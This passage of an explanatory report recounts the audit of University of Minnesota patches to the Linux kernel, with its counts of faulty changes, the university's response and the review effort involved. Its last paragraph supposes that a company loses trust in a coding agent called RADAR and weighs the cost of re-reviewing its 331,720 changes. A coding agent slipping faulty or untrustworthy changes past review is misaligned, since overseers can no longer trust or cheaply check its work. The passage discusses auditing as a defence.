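| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but already fixed or reverted | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect and withdrawn at the author's request | 1 |

The 39 include the correct change from the study, which the developers removed because of its false name. That leaves 64 faulty changes, or 15% of the total, all of which had passed the original review. Other developers had already found 25 of these during their normal work. An early count had found a higher rate, with 42 bad changes among 190, or 22%. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, observed that the researchers had accidentally added dozens of bugs after failing to insert any deliberately.

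The audit found no hidden campaign of sabotage. The university said that its other contributions, including those of April 2021, were in good faith. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) accepted the audit's results but named an email address that the audit had missed. A visiting student had sent four changes from that address, none of which the developers had accepted.

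The work took about two weeks, with help from 85 developers. Mason and colleagues do not report the hours. If each change took 30 minutes, the total would be about 218 hours, or nearly six hours for each of the 38 faults that the audit newly found. Among readers commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one objected that Kroah-Hartman had imposed a lot of extra work on maintainers, while another wanted everything suspicious reverted immediately. Reverting everything would have removed 349 correct changes, many of which had fixed real bugs.

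A company that lost trust in a coding agent could have much more to review. Re-reading the 331,720 changes that RADAR had landed, at 30 minutes each, would take one person about 83 years of full-time work. The audit records described earlier would let the company start with the most suspect changes.
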